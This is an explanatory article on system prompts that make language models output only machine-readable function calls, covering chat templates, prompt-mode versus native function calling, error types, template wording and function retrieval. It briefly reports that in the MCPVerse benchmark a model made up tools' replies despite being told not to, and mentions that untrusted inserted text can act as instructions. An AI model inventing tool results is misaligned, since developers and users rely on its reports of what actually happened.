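# System prompts that make language models output only machine-readable actions

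## Chat models, system prompts and actions

Language models output text, so software that lets a model book a trip, edit a spreadsheet or steer a robot has to turn that text into commands. It can do this only if the text has a form that a program recognises. Chat models mostly write for people, and they put greetings and explanations around the part the program needs. A simple remedy is an *action-only prompt*, a set of standing instructions that specifies the form of a command and forbids any other text.

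In a well-documented early case, Xu, Hong and colleagues at the AI hardware company SambaNova Systems used a system prompt to make freely downloadable models "exclusively generate API calls" (*On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, 2023). An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs. In their smallest example, the API has two functions, one that moves a robot to a position (x, y) and one that raises its arm by a given height. If the goal is to move the robot to (20, 30), the correct output is the single line `robot.move_to(20, 30)`, with no other text.

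### How a chat model comes to chat

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each possible next token a probability, $p(x_{N+1} \mid x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_N)$. The software running the model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end.

This procedure does not make a model answer questions or carry out orders. A base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, continues a prompt with text likely to follow it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

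To get answers, developers train the model further on conversations in a fixed format, the *chat template*. The template labels each message with a role (system, user or assistant) and separates the messages with special tokens. It joins them into one text that ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model generates its reply by continuing this text, as it would any other document.

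Each model family has its own template. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists the role markers of every model it tests and reports entirely different token sequences for the same roles. Templates also differ in what they contain besides markers, as shown by the three printed in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024). Qwen2.5's template opens with a system message that introduces the model as a helpful assistant. Llama 3.1's has a system message with a date and the model's knowledge cutoff, and Qwen3's has no system message but puts an empty pair of "think" tags before the answer. The same developer instruction is therefore surrounded by different text in different models.

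That instruction usually goes into the system role. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation to guide how the model responds. The user normally doesn't write or see it. Lambert mentions system prompts that supply the date, correct unwanted behaviour or make the model talk like a pirate. Like any other text that precedes the model's output, a system prompt makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, but it can't force the model to follow it.

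Xu and colleagues use the term "system prompt" more loosely. The three open models they focus on (LLaMA, StarCoder and CodeGen) had no chat training and so no system role. The "system prompt" is the first part of the text the model continues. When they tested chat models, they only added labels for the human and the bot.

Chat models explain so much partly because of how developers train them after they have learned to answer prompts. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the chat model towards replies that the second model scores highly. According to Lambert, the average rater often likes a longer and more complete answer, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. Replies therefore get longer, and they also pick up headings, bullet points and stock openers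 such as "Certainly!". Even in a short reply to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the chat model Tülu 3 405B named George W. Bush and then added the dates of both terms in office. The dates may be useful to a person, but a program that needs only the name has to remove them.

Nobody in this process checks whether a program could run the reply. A rater who sees two answers to the robot goal might well prefer the one that explains what `move_to` does.

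Chat training can't fully explain why models write prose instead of actions, because the main models in the 2023 study had none. A base model will also write prose if the text so far looks like the start of a tutorial. Xu and colleagues worded their robot goal as a question, "how to move a robot to (20, 30)?", and on the web that sort of question is usually followed by an explanation.

### Actions, parsers and two ways to call a function

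An *action* is a piece of output that a program can execute, such as a function call with its arguments. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how the model emits a call and the surrounding system runs it, since that system holds the code of the functions, the addresses of the services and the passwords. A program called a *parser* reads the model's output and either turns it into an executable call or rejects it. For the robot, a simple parser would look for a known function name followed by the right number of values in brackets.

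Some tasks end after one round of this. In others, the system feeds the result of each call back to the model, which writes the next call, until the task is done or the model stops without finishing it. A reply that the parser can't read wastes tokens in this setting. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested compact formats meant to save tokens by replacing JSON, the text format with braces and quotation marks that programs commonly use to exchange data. But when models had to write their calls in the new formats, failed parses in multi-round tasks set off extra rounds of reasoning, and one model, Qwen3-32B, used up to 11% more tokens than with plain JSON.

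A developer can get a model to produce function calls in two ways. In *prompt mode*, the developer describes the functions and the output format in ordinary prompt text, and a parser extracts the calls from the raw reply. The 2023 study used this method. In *native function calling*, the developer passes the functions through a dedicated interface, and the model answers in a call syntax it was trained on. The interface returns the calls in a separate field, so the developer's program doesn't have to extract them from the prose. Kutschka and Geiger trace the convention to an interface that OpenAI introduced in 2023 and that most providers have since adopted. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, use "function calling" and "tool use" interchangeably, while Lambert reserves "function calling" for calls whose arguments must fit a declared schema,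 a formal list of the parameters and their types.

Native function calling has not made the system prompt unnecessary. Lambert's sample of training data for function calling has a system prompt that introduces the available functions, so these models also learn to make calls from a text description. A prompt may also forbid prose even when the interface separates calls from text. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) passes its functions through the native interface and still instructs the model to emit calls "with no additional prose".

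What native calling adds, besides the separate field, is practice. The model has seen that syntax many times before, and for some models this matters a great deal. *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, ran the same models both ways, once with native calls and once with the function descriptions in the system prompt:

| Score with | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Claude-4-Sonnet |
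|---|---|---|---|
| Few tools, native calls | 46.80 | 56.64 | 62.28 |
| Few tools, prompt mode | 45.79 | 55.05 | 35.55 |
| Standard set, native calls | 32.23 | 52.13 | 62.36 |
| Standard set, prompt mode | 24.92 | 41.43 | 15.10 |

With few tools, prompt mode barely changed the two DeepSeek models' scores, but Claude-4-Sonnet lost almost half its score. With the standard set of tools, Claude-4-Sonnet lost about three quarters. *MCPVerse* attributes these losses to a mismatch between the call format in the prompt and the one from the model's training, and reports that the model often made up the tools' replies although the prompt forbade it. One model and one prompt are too little evidence to conclude that prompt mode is bad for closed models in general.

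Some researchers use prompt mode despite the handicap. *MCPVerse* used it to get around limits on how many tools the native interfaces accept. Kutschka and Geiger needed it to study formats other than JSON, because the native interfaces return calls only as JSON.

### The robot and three kinds of error

Xu and colleagues sort the failures of their models into three kinds, and show each of them on the robot.

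| Kind of error | Output for the goal "(20, 30)" | What happens when a program runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | `robot.raise_arm(20)` | The arm goes up and the robot stays where it is |
| Wrong arguments | `robot.move_to(30, 20)` | The robot goes to the wrong place |
| Non-executable output | An English sentence that first creates a robot with `robot = Robot()` and then gives `robot.move_to(20, 30)` | Nothing moves, because the sentence is not code |

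A human reader would judge the last output the best of the three because it contains exactly the right call, but it is the only one a parser rejects. The other two are well-formed calls to functions that exist, so the parser accepts them and the robot does the wrong thing. The robot may not get a second try. Xu and colleagues score only one output per goal, with random sampling switched off, reasoning that in practice an action runs once and nobody can reset the world afterwards.

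Using a cleverer parser to extract the buried call from the sentence doesn't quite work in this example, because the reply also contains `robot = Robot()`. Neither of the two documented functions creates a robot, but a parser that ran everything resembling code would run that line too.

An action-only prompt is meant to prevent non-executable output. It may also help a model choose the right function or fill in the right values, but this has to be tested experimentally. In the 2023 results, the prompt alone helped mainly with simple tasks.

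Xu and colleagues classify each failed reply by the first error that applies, checking for non-executable output, then the wrong function, then wrong arguments. They therefore count a chatty reply that also picks the wrong function as non-executable, though it would still fail without the chat. On a weather service, 23 of 100 requests to StarCoder failed as non-executable, but a prompt that fixed all of those would not necessarily have raised the success rate by 23 points, because some of the replies may also have had the wrong function or arguments.

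### Why open-weight models

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many papers, including the SambaNova study, call these models "open-source". In 2023, open-weight models were far behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at this kind of work.

Xu and colleagues give a commercial reason for using open models. A company that automates its own software through an outside model has to send that model its internal data and a description of how the software works. They point to press reports from earlier that year that Samsung had banned its staff from using AI tools such as ChatGPT after a leak, and that JPMorgan had restricted the use of ChatGPT. Besides security they name "robustness", presumably meaning that a business process shouldn't depend on a service that someone else can change or switch off. Open weights also let a developer train the model further, which OpenAI did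 not offer for GPT-4 at the time. SambaNova had a commercial interest in this argument because it sold hardware on which customers could run such models, though the concern about private data doesn't depend on that.

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) turns to the same models for a different reason, arguing that the opaque inner workings of closed models hold back work by the wider community. The project appeared two months after the SambaNova study, and both teams named their benchmark ToolBench, which has caused some confusion. SambaNova's ToolBench has eight tasks with 232 functions, including weather queries, home search and Google Sheets. ToolLLM's is a training set of about 126,000 examples built on 16,464 functions from an online marketplace. Scores on the two are not comparable. Recent papers that write only "ToolBench" may well mean the larger one, as *ToolOmni* (2026) does.

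Xu and colleagues borrowed the idea of the prompt from chatbots, where developers already used a text at the start to set the style of the replies. They cite Sparrow, a research chatbot from DeepMind described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Sparrow's developers started from a base model, Chinchilla, and put a hand-written dialogue before every conversation, in which an agent behaves well towards a user. Each turn began with the speaker's name and a colon. With this prompt alone, before any training on dialogue, the model produced correctly formatted turns most of the time.

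One version of Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot, had in its prompt an extra speaker called "Search Query", and the software sent whatever the model wrote under that name straight to Google. Xu and colleagues had a program act on everything the model wrote. They also added explicit instructions to write only code, whereas the Sparrow prompt had relied on demonstrating good behaviour.

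## How the prompt fixes a format and forbids prose

Xu and colleagues wrote their system prompt in the first person, as if the model were introducing itself. The first words they print are "As the AI API Assistant, my focus is on assembling the APIs". Further down comes a promise in slightly broken English, "Within the three ticks I will be generate code only". They leave gaps in the printed version, so the full text is longer. Paraphrased, and with the robot's goal filled in, the printed part looks like this:

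```
ROLE            I am the AI API Assistant. I put API calls in the right
                order, with no new APIs and no needless information.
FUNCTION LIST   # moves the robot to (x, y)
                robot.move_to(x, y)
                # raises the arm by some height
                robot.raise_arm(height)
CODE ONLY       Between the three ticks I write nothing but code.
LAYOUT          Task: the goal
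                Action: one call per line
DEMONSTRATIONS  Task: another goal
                Action: the right calls for it
GOAL            Task: how to move a robot to (20, 30)?
CUE             Action:
```

### What each piece does to the next token

The study's experiments add or remove the whole system prompt and, separately, the demonstrations. No run tests the role, the layout, or the ban on prose separately. Most claims about a single part of the prompt therefore rest on how a model picks tokens, not on measurements.

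The role is probably the weakest part of the prompt. A text whose narrator is an "AI API Assistant" is more likely to contain function calls than a text about robots in general, so the role makes code tokens slightly more likely. But the word "assistant" may also make prose more likely, because assistants in written dialogues tend to explain themselves.

The promise to avoid "introducing any new APIs or unnecessary information" covers two errors. The first is inventing functions, such as the `Robot()` in the chatty robot reply, and Xu and colleagues saw open models make up function names. The second, adding "unnecessary information", is much vaguer. If most of the code in a model's training data appeared next to explanations, the model is unlikely to treat an explanation as unnecessary.

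The function list works more directly. Models readily copy strings from their context, so listing `robot.move_to` in the prompt makes a model far more likely to write it than a plausible invention such as `robot.go_to`. Xu and colleagues' results on the weather task are some evidence for this. When they withheld all documentation and demonstrations, GPT-4 could still pick the right function, but the open models struggled. However, each function in the robot example has an English comment above it, and a model that continues the pattern may write an unwanted one above its own call.

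The layout consists of the labels "Task:" and "Action:", with placeholder calls such as `API_function_name1(args1, args2)` after the second. The labels present the goal as an entry in a form, so the robot question after "Task:" leads the model to fill in the "Action:" field instead of writing a tutorial. The placeholders show that this field takes function calls, and that a goal may need several, without favouring any real function.

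"Three ticks" presumably means the triple backticks that mark a block of code in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. In the text that models learn from, opening backticks are nearly always followed by code, so an English sentence becomes unlikely there. After the closing backticks, one becomes likely, since tutorials usually go on to explain the code. The study's software dealt with this by cutting off each output at *stop sequences*, strings chosen for each task that mark where the program stops reading.

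The demonstrations show the same layout with real content. Several pairs of "Task:" and "Action:" make a base model likely to write a call after the last "Action:". It is then likely to continue with a new "Task:" and an invented goal, which is useless but easy to cut off. Of the prompt's parts, the demonstrations have the best evidence. On the home-search task, LLaMA-30B reached none of the goals from the documentation alone, and StarCoder reached 7%. With three demonstrations per goal, and still no system prompt, they reached 66% and 82%. Some of that gain must come from better choices of function and value, since success requires those too.

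The closing cue ends the prompt where a call should come next. It is a label that precedes code everywhere else in the prompt, so a prose opening such as "You can create a robot with" would break the pattern. A base model begins its output directly after this label. For a chat model, the template's marker for the assistant's turn usually comes in between, which probably weakens the cue and may be why later prompts mostly omit it.

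### Three later templates

The 2023 prompt used "I" and included a promise to write code, while prompts for chat models use "you" and order the model to write nothing but code. A widely copied example comes from the prompt mode of BFCL, the leaderboard of Patil and colleagues. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) prints it in full. The prompt describes the model as an expert in composing functions, shows the format for a list of calls, forbids other text and ends with the available functions.

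The prompt in *DroidCall* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is for small models that operate an Android phone through 24 functions, such as setting an alarm or composing an email. *DroidCall* splits the instructions over two messages. The system prompt contains the role and a mild ban on prose. The user message contains the functions, the format, an optional example, a stronger ban in capitals ("ONLY RETURN THE FUNCTION CALLS"), and finally the goal.

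*MCPVerse* has tasks that take several rounds, and its prompt asks for all the calls of a round in one JSON list.

| Template | Action syntax | Wording of the ban | Delimiters | Examples | Exit into text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Function calls, one per line | "generate code only" | Three ticks | Retrieved demonstrations | None in the printed part |
| BFCL, as in Dang and Ermon | List of Python-style calls, or a JSON array in a second version | "You SHOULD NOT include any other text in the response" | Square brackets of the list | None, only placeholder calls | If no function fits or a parameter is missing |
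| Xie and colleagues | JSON array of numbered calls, or Python assignments | "NO OTHER INFORMATION SHOULD BE RETURNED" | Brackets of the array; a chosen separator around Python code after fine-tuning | Optional slot | If no function fits or a parameter is missing |
| *MCPVerse* | One JSON list of calls | No "text before or after the list" | Brackets of the list | None, only placeholder calls | A short summary once the task is solved |

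These prompts are related, so their agreement is weak evidence that the wording works well. *MCPVerse* credits its prompt mode to the approach of Patil and colleagues, and its prompt opens with the same sentence as BFCL's. *Live API-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-step calling, derives its prompts from BFCL and adds three examples. The ungrammatical condition "If none of the function can be used" appears in the prompts of *DroidCall*, *Live API-Bench* and *ToolPRM* (2025), a method for improving function calls by checking them in small steps.

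Some of the copied wording doesn't clearly forbid prose. *DroidCall* and *Live API-Bench* tell the model to return only the function call "in tools call sections", but their printed instructions don't explain what such a section is. The sentence could be read as a rule about where calls go, with prose allowed everywhere else. The BFCL version printed by Dang and Ermon avoids this ambiguity by using "in your response" instead. *Live API-Bench* and *ToolPRM* also include the rule that "NO other text MUST be included", which literally means only that other text isn't compulsory. Models presumably read it as a ban, as people do, but none of these studies compared different wordings.

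The position of the ban differs as much as its wording. In *MCPVerse*, the function descriptions come after the rules, so in the standard set-up about 44,000 tokens of descriptions separate the ban from the user's goal. In *DroidCall*, only a few words separate them. An instruction closer to the reply may well have more influence on its first token, but neither study tested this by moving the ban.

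Xie and colleagues tested the effect of examples while keeping the format and the ban on prose in place. Adding examples raised exact accuracy from 31.5% to 60.5% for Llama3.2-1B and from 77% to 80.5% for GPT-4o. This fits the idea that weaker models learn the format more from seeing it than from reading a description. But exact accuracy also counts wrong functions and values as errors, so the examples may have helped with those too. Without an example, the capitalised reminder to answer "LIKE THE EXAMPLE ABOVE" can refer only to the placeholders in the format description.

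The action syntax affects the length of both the prompt and the reply. With full instructions, the JSON version of the *DroidCall* prompt averages 1,368 tokens and the Python version 932. Xie and colleagues still used JSON for models they had not fine-tuned, because it worked better. They had expected Python to work better, since models see so much code in training.

### A format rule without a ban, and the reverse

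An action-only prompt contains two instructions that are easy to run together. The *format rule* tells the model what an action must look like, and the *ban on prose* tells it to write nothing else. *Live API-Bench* gives each its own line, while *ToolPRM* joins them in one sentence. A prompt can have either without the other. For the robot, suppose the format rule requires each call to stand on its own line after the word `CALL`. These replies would then be acceptable:

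| | With a ban on prose | Without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| With the format rule | `CALL robot.move_to(20, 30)` | "The robot only has to drive there." and, on the next line, `CALL robot.move_to(20, 30)` |
| Without a format rule | `{"move": [20, 30]}`, or `goto 20 30`, or `robot.move_to(20, 30)` | "You can move the robot by calling `robot.move_to` with the two coordinates." |

A simple program can run both replies in the top row, because it only has to look for lines that start with `CALL`. In the bottom left cell, all three replies obey the ban on prose, yet a parser written for one of them rejects the other two. A developer who can keep only one of the two instructions should keep the format rule.

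Some prompts use delimiters to separate calls from prose instead of forbidding prose. *SEAL* (2026), a method for training tool-using models, uses a template in the style of the Qwen models that asks for each call as a JSON object between a pair of tags and doesn't restrict the text around them. The default prompt of *LFM2-MCP*, a program hosted on Hugging Face, puts special markers around a list of Python-like calls and tells the model to answer the user directly when no tool is needed. This approach works only if ordinary prose doesn't contain the markers and the model writes both the opening and the closing one.

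A prompt in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, lets the model decide whether to call a function, and forbids other text only if it does. Under this rule, a reply must be either all prose or all function calls, so the program can tell which it is from the first characters.

Prompts in ordinary chat software often forbid extra prose without specifying an output format. Microsoft's *System Prompts*, which documents the built-in prompts for its scripting tool GenAIScript, includes one with the instruction "no yapping, no extra sentences". This shortens answers for a human reader but leaves their format unpredictable for a program that has to parse them.

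The ban on prose corrects a habit of the model, and habits change between versions. OpenAI's *prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 Astra describes the model as more concise by default and advises developers to revisit instructions such as "be concise". Text the developer didn't write may also shape these habits. Willison (2025) reports that GPT-5 seems to have a hidden system prompt, separate from the developer's, when a program uses it through OpenAI's API. The format rule, by contrast, gives the model information. However terse a model becomes, it can't guess that a particular parser requires the word `CALL`.

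A prompt can also forbid the machine-readable format and ask for analysis instead. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) divides the work of writing a function call among several model instances. One selects the function, one extracts the arguments and one checks the types, and the prompt for each says "Do not output a function-call JSON object; provide analysis only". Only a final step writes the call. In the robot example, the first three instances would write about positions and coordinates, and would break the instruction if they wrote `robot.move_to(20, 30)` as a JSON call.

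Models can break one of the two instructions and keep the other, as Dang and Ermon show with replies from Dream-7B. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions at once, so an explanation based on next-token prediction fits it only loosely. When a user asked which category the query "Need ATM location" belonged to, it named the right category in an English sentence, despite the ban, and made no call. Like the robot goal, the request was a question, and the model answered it. In other cases it wrote no prose but got the call wrong, which a stricter ban would not have prevented. It called `todo.complete` when the available function was `todo`, and it wrote `PerPage` where the function required `perPage`.

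### What a program can tolerate

An order to write no other text has borderline cases. A program can safely ignore extra text if it can find where the action starts and ends without interpreting the rest, and if nothing in the rest could be mistaken for an action.

A comment inside code is the mildest case:

```
robot.move_to(20, 30)  # drive to the target
```

The comment is an explanation in English, which on a strict reading is prose, but it is also legal Python, so it satisfies the 2023 order to write only code. Python ignores it when the line runs. The syntax trees that Patil and colleagues use to compare calls also omit comments. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tests a set-up in which the action is a whole Python script and scores only what the script prints, so comments can't affect the score. But the JSON standard doesn't allow comments, and an ordinary JSON parser rejects an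 entire object if it contains one.

Even within a single study, extra words around a command can matter in one task and not in another. In the 2023 weather task, the scorer ran the first line that began with `curl`, a command that sends a web request, and ignored every other line. A friendly sentence on the line above did not affect the score unless it used up the 128-token output limit before the command was complete. For requests to delete a favourite cat picture, Xu and colleagues instead compared the output word for word with the reference answer, because deleting the same picture twice would fail. One added comment would have made a correct command count as wrong.

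A Markdown fence contains no explanation, only backticks and perhaps the name of a language. The 2023 prompt apparently calls for a fence, while the rule in *MCPVerse* against text before the list excludes one. A JSON parser that receives the raw reply fails at the first backtick, and this happens often enough that researchers have measured it. A program can easily strip a fence without interpreting anything, because the fence has a fixed form and stands at the edges of the reply. Xie and colleagues went further when they used GPT-4-turbo to generate the *DroidCall* data. The model did not always keep to the format, so they wrote one filter that searches each reply for JSON and extracts it, and another that discards anything with the wrong structure. This leniency is reasonable for a dataset, where a bad extraction spoils one example, but it could make a robot run a call that the model had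 mentioned only as something to avoid.

A "reasoning" field puts the explanation inside the action:

```
{"reasoning": "The goal is a position, so the robot must drive.",
 "name": "move_to",
 "arguments": {"x": 20, "y": 30}}
```

A JSON function call can contain prose and still be valid JSON if the model writes a thought in an extra field. A program that reads only the function name and arguments ignores this field, but a program that checks the object against a strict schema rejects the object unless the schema lists the field. Adding the field therefore violates the format unless the format rule provides for it. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) reports results for calls alone separately from results for calls with a written thought, because the thought can affect which call the model makes.

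A required format can even consist mostly of prose. For a set of maths problems, Dang and Ermon use a prompt that requires step-by-step reasoning in words, with every formula between double angle brackets. The program can then pick out the formulas.

Many current models also produce a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace is entirely prose and can be long, but it may never reach the program that uses the output. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran its models on vLLM, a program that serves open-weight models to other software. Its set-up lists one parser for tool calls and another for reasoning. When the reasoning parser works, the trace arrives in a separate field or not at all, and the ban on prose applies only to the final answer. The model still generates the trace, so the ban doesn't save the time or tokens spent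 on it. The parser must also match the model's own markers, or the whole trace can appear as ordinary text before the tool call. Finding the right parser isn't always possible. The evaluators found reports that developers had trained the Velvet models for tool calling, but no details of the syntax.

The opposite case is an answer in ordinary words that a program can read without trouble. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, replace JSON calls with natural-language output and separate the choice of a tool from the writing of the reply. For the robot, a plain-word choice could take this form:

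```
move the robot: YES
raise the arm: NO
```

This list contains no code, so a prompt that demands "code only" would forbid it. But every line has a known beginning and one of two possible endings, so the parser needs only a lookup. It can even handle "YES, because the goal is a position" if it reads only the first word after the colon. The list doesn't give the position itself, so the coordinates 20 and 30 have to come from a second step, which also needs a format.

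## How goals, functions and examples are inserted for each request

Most of an action-only prompt is fixed wording that a developer writes once. The rest consists of slots, which a program fills with new text for each request. The template of Xu and colleagues has three slots: the user's goal, a list of functions and a list of demonstrations. If the program leaves out a function required for the goal, good instructions in the fixed wording won't help.

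### From the goal to the calls

Xu and colleagues write $g$ for the goal and $\mathcal{D}$ for the pool of all available functions with their documentation. A *retriever* $\mathcal{R}$ is a search component that picks the functions most relevant to the goal:

$$\mathcal{D}_g = \mathcal{R}(g, \mathcal{D})$$

The software puts the goal and the subset $\mathcal{D}_g$ into the prompt. The model, which they call the action generator $\mathcal{A}$, then produces the calls:

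$$C_g = \mathcal{A}(g, \mathcal{D}_g, O)$$

Here $O$ is optional information, such as the result of an earlier call. In a single-step task $O$ is empty, and the model writes all its calls at once. In a multi-step task, $O$ is the observation that the environment $\mathcal{E}$ returned for the previous batch of calls:

$$O_i = \mathcal{E}(C_{g,i}), \qquad C_{g,i+1} = \mathcal{A}(g, \mathcal{D}_g, O_i)$$

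The loop ends when the environment reaches an exit state. In the study's online-shopping task, the model has two actions, `search[text]` and `click[button]`, and each observation is the text of a web page. A run succeeds if the model buys a suitable product within 25 steps.

In these formulas, $\mathcal{D}_g$ stays the same at every step. The retriever searches once, using only the goal, so a function that becomes necessary after a surprising observation may be missing for the whole run. Read literally, the formulas also mean that the prompt contains only the latest observation and none of the model's earlier calls. Systems built on chat models usually append every call and result to the conversation, which preserves the history but lengthens the prompt at each step. The model reads everything in the prompt as one text, so text inserted from an untrusted source can act as instructions.

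The retriever was optional in 2023. Xu and colleagues included it because models accepted only a limited amount of text, 2,048 tokens for LLaMA and CodeGen. In most of their tasks, the software could fit every function in the prompt and did so. It selected ten functions per request for only two tasks, Google Sheets (108 functions) and a simulator of household activities (40 functions). Their breakdown of errors comes from the weather task, where all nine functions were in the prompt, so it doesn't measure how often a retriever causes a failure.

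### One request from start to finish

Suppose the robot has six functions and the prompt has room for two. The retriever is BM25, a standard ranking method that Xu and colleagues apparently also used. BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Here it searches only the descriptions and ignores word endings and very common words such as "to" and "how". The scores are invented.

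| Function | Description | Score for "how to move a robot to (20, 30)?" | Score for "drive over to (20, 30)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `robot.move_to(x, y)` | moves the robot to (x, y) | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| `robot.stop()` | stops the robot | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| `robot.turn(angle)` | turns the robot by an angle | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| `robot.set_speed(v)` | sets how fast the wheels drive | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| `robot.battery()` | reports the charge left for driving | 0.0 | 1.2 |
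| `robot.raise_arm(height)` | raises the arm by some height | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the goal "how to move a robot to (20, 30)?", `move_to` and `stop` have the highest scores. The software inserts both, along with the goal. Without demonstrations, the assembled prompt looks like this:

```
(fixed wording: role)
# moves the robot to (x, y)
robot.move_to(x, y)
# stops the robot
robot.stop()
(fixed wording: code only, layout)
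Task: how to move a robot to (20, 30)?
Action:
```

The model continues with `robot.move_to(20, 30)`. The parser accepts the call because `move_to` is one of the inserted functions and takes two values. The robot then drives to (20, 30).

Now suppose the user types "drive over to (20, 30)" instead. The only useful word is "drive", which doesn't appear in the description of `move_to`. The software therefore inserts `set_speed` and `battery`, and the model might answer:

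```
robot.set_speed(20)
```

This reply follows the format, with one call to a listed function, the right number of values and no prose. The parser accepts it, but the robot doesn't move. No other sequence of calls to these two functions would move it to (20, 30) either, so a model that obeys the prompt can't complete the task. The model might guess that a function called `move_to` exists, but the prompt forbids new functions, and a parser that accepts only the inserted ones would reject the call.

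Real function pools have the same problem with wording. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested BM25 on a benchmark where a question about "time dilation" may require a tool with a name like `reflect_notes`. BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 33% of queries. Retrievers based on embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, did so for 57% to 60%. Such retrievers would probably match "drive" to "moves", but they still ranked a wrong tool first for about four queries in ten.

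Many published accuracy figures leave out retrieval errors. Xie and colleagues built an Android app with an embedding retriever that runs on the phone, but they measured accuracy with what they call a "fake retriever", which always supplies the right functions. Their 77% for GPT-4o without examples is therefore the accuracy when retrieval never fails, and users of an app with a real retriever should expect less.

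### Choosing the demonstrations

A separate retriever selects the demonstrations. The number of possible combinations of calls grows exponentially with the number of functions, $n$, so a developer can't write an example of each. Xu and colleagues instead ask for a pool in which every function appears in at least one demonstration, so the pool's size grows only in proportion to $n$. For each request, the retriever picks the demonstrations whose goals are closest in meaning to the user's. In the main experiments, the software inserts three.

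Xu and colleagues tested this on a tool for finding homes. It has 15 functions: one sets the location, one chooses between buying and renting, twelve set criteria such as price or number of bedrooms, and one starts the search. The pool contained ten demonstrations, and none of the 100 test goals needed the same combination of functions as any demonstration. With three demonstrations per goal, the share of goals reached rose from 0% to 52% for CodeGen and from 77% to 97% for GPT-4. They report gains of "up to 79%" for open models, although the largest gain in their detailed results is StarCoder's 75 points.

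The test was harder than their own rule required, because they deliberately kept three of the criterion functions out of every demonstration. To use those, a model had to rely on the function list. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because every valid search follows the same order. It starts with the location and the choice between buying and renting, continues with the criteria and ends with the search call, so a new combination mostly just changes the criteria. Any demonstration shows this order, but a bare list of functions doesn't necessarily show it. That may be why the open models went from almost no successes to a majority.

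To measure how far a test goal is from the demonstrations, Xu and colleagues imagine editing a demonstration's calls at random until they match the test's. Each call in the demonstration $e$ has a one-half chance of being correctly kept or dropped, and each function that the test $t$ still needs has a chance of one in $|\mathcal{D}|$ of being picked from the pool:

$$p(t \mid e, \mathcal{D}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{|e|} \left(\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\right)^{|t \setminus e|}$$

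For example, with a pool of ten functions and a demonstration with four calls, a test goal that needs three of those calls and two others has probability $p = (1/2)^4 (1/10)^2$, or 1 in 1,600. The distance is the logarithm of $1/p$, and a task's score is the average distance from each test goal to its nearest demonstration.

Home Search scores 7.3 for how far its demonstrations are from the goal, and a trip-booking task scores 11.1. With three demonstrations, the three main open models reached 52% to 82% of the goals in Home Search but 28% to 52% in trip booking. This fits the idea that demonstrations help less when they are further from the goal. But trip booking also has stricter rules about the order of calls, which the score does not measure.

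Demonstrations can sometimes make up for a function that the function retriever missed. If the pool pairs the goal "drive to the door at (5, 0)" with the answer `robot.move_to(5, 0)`, the model can copy the function's name from there. In Xu and colleagues' tabletop task, in which a robot arm moves blocks and bowls, the software inserted demonstrations but no function list. GPT-4 solved 81% of the cases this way and LLaMA-30B solved 34%, so weaker models may need more help.

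### How many functions to show

A longer function list is more likely to contain the right function, but it also gives the model more wrong ones to choose from. If $d^*$ is the right function, the two effects multiply:

$$P(\text{model picks } d^*) = P(d^* \in \mathcal{D}_g) \times P(\text{model picks } d^* \mid d^* \in \mathcal{D}_g)$$

Repantis and colleagues at Meta measured both factors. They pooled 370 functions from BFCL, ranked them with BM25 for each of 120 test queries, and required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick exactly one from the list.

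| Functions shown | Right function in the list | Picked, if in the list | Picked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The average of 2.2 comes from a small program that goes down the ranking and decides after each function whether to stop. Repantis and colleagues emphasise that Claude chose better from these shorter lists, but always showing five functions did slightly better overall, by about two queries out of 120. The gap was larger for the 23 queries where BM25 ranked the right function second to fifth. Claude picked the right function for 61% of these when shown five, and for about 48% with the adaptive lists, which often stopped before reaching it. For a developer with a mediocre retriever, leaving out the right function does more harm than showing extra ones.

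Very long lists add little coverage, however. Always showing 50 functions included the right one for 90.8% of queries, while another version of the stopping program, which searched further down the ranking, included it for 90.3% and showed 7.4 functions on average. The stopping program learns from a reward that is larger when the right function appears in a shorter list. A random list of $K$ functions out of $N$ contains the right one with probability $K/N$, and the reward for including it is $-\log_2(K/N)$. With 370 functions, that is about 6.2 bits for a list of five and 2.9 bits for a list of 50.

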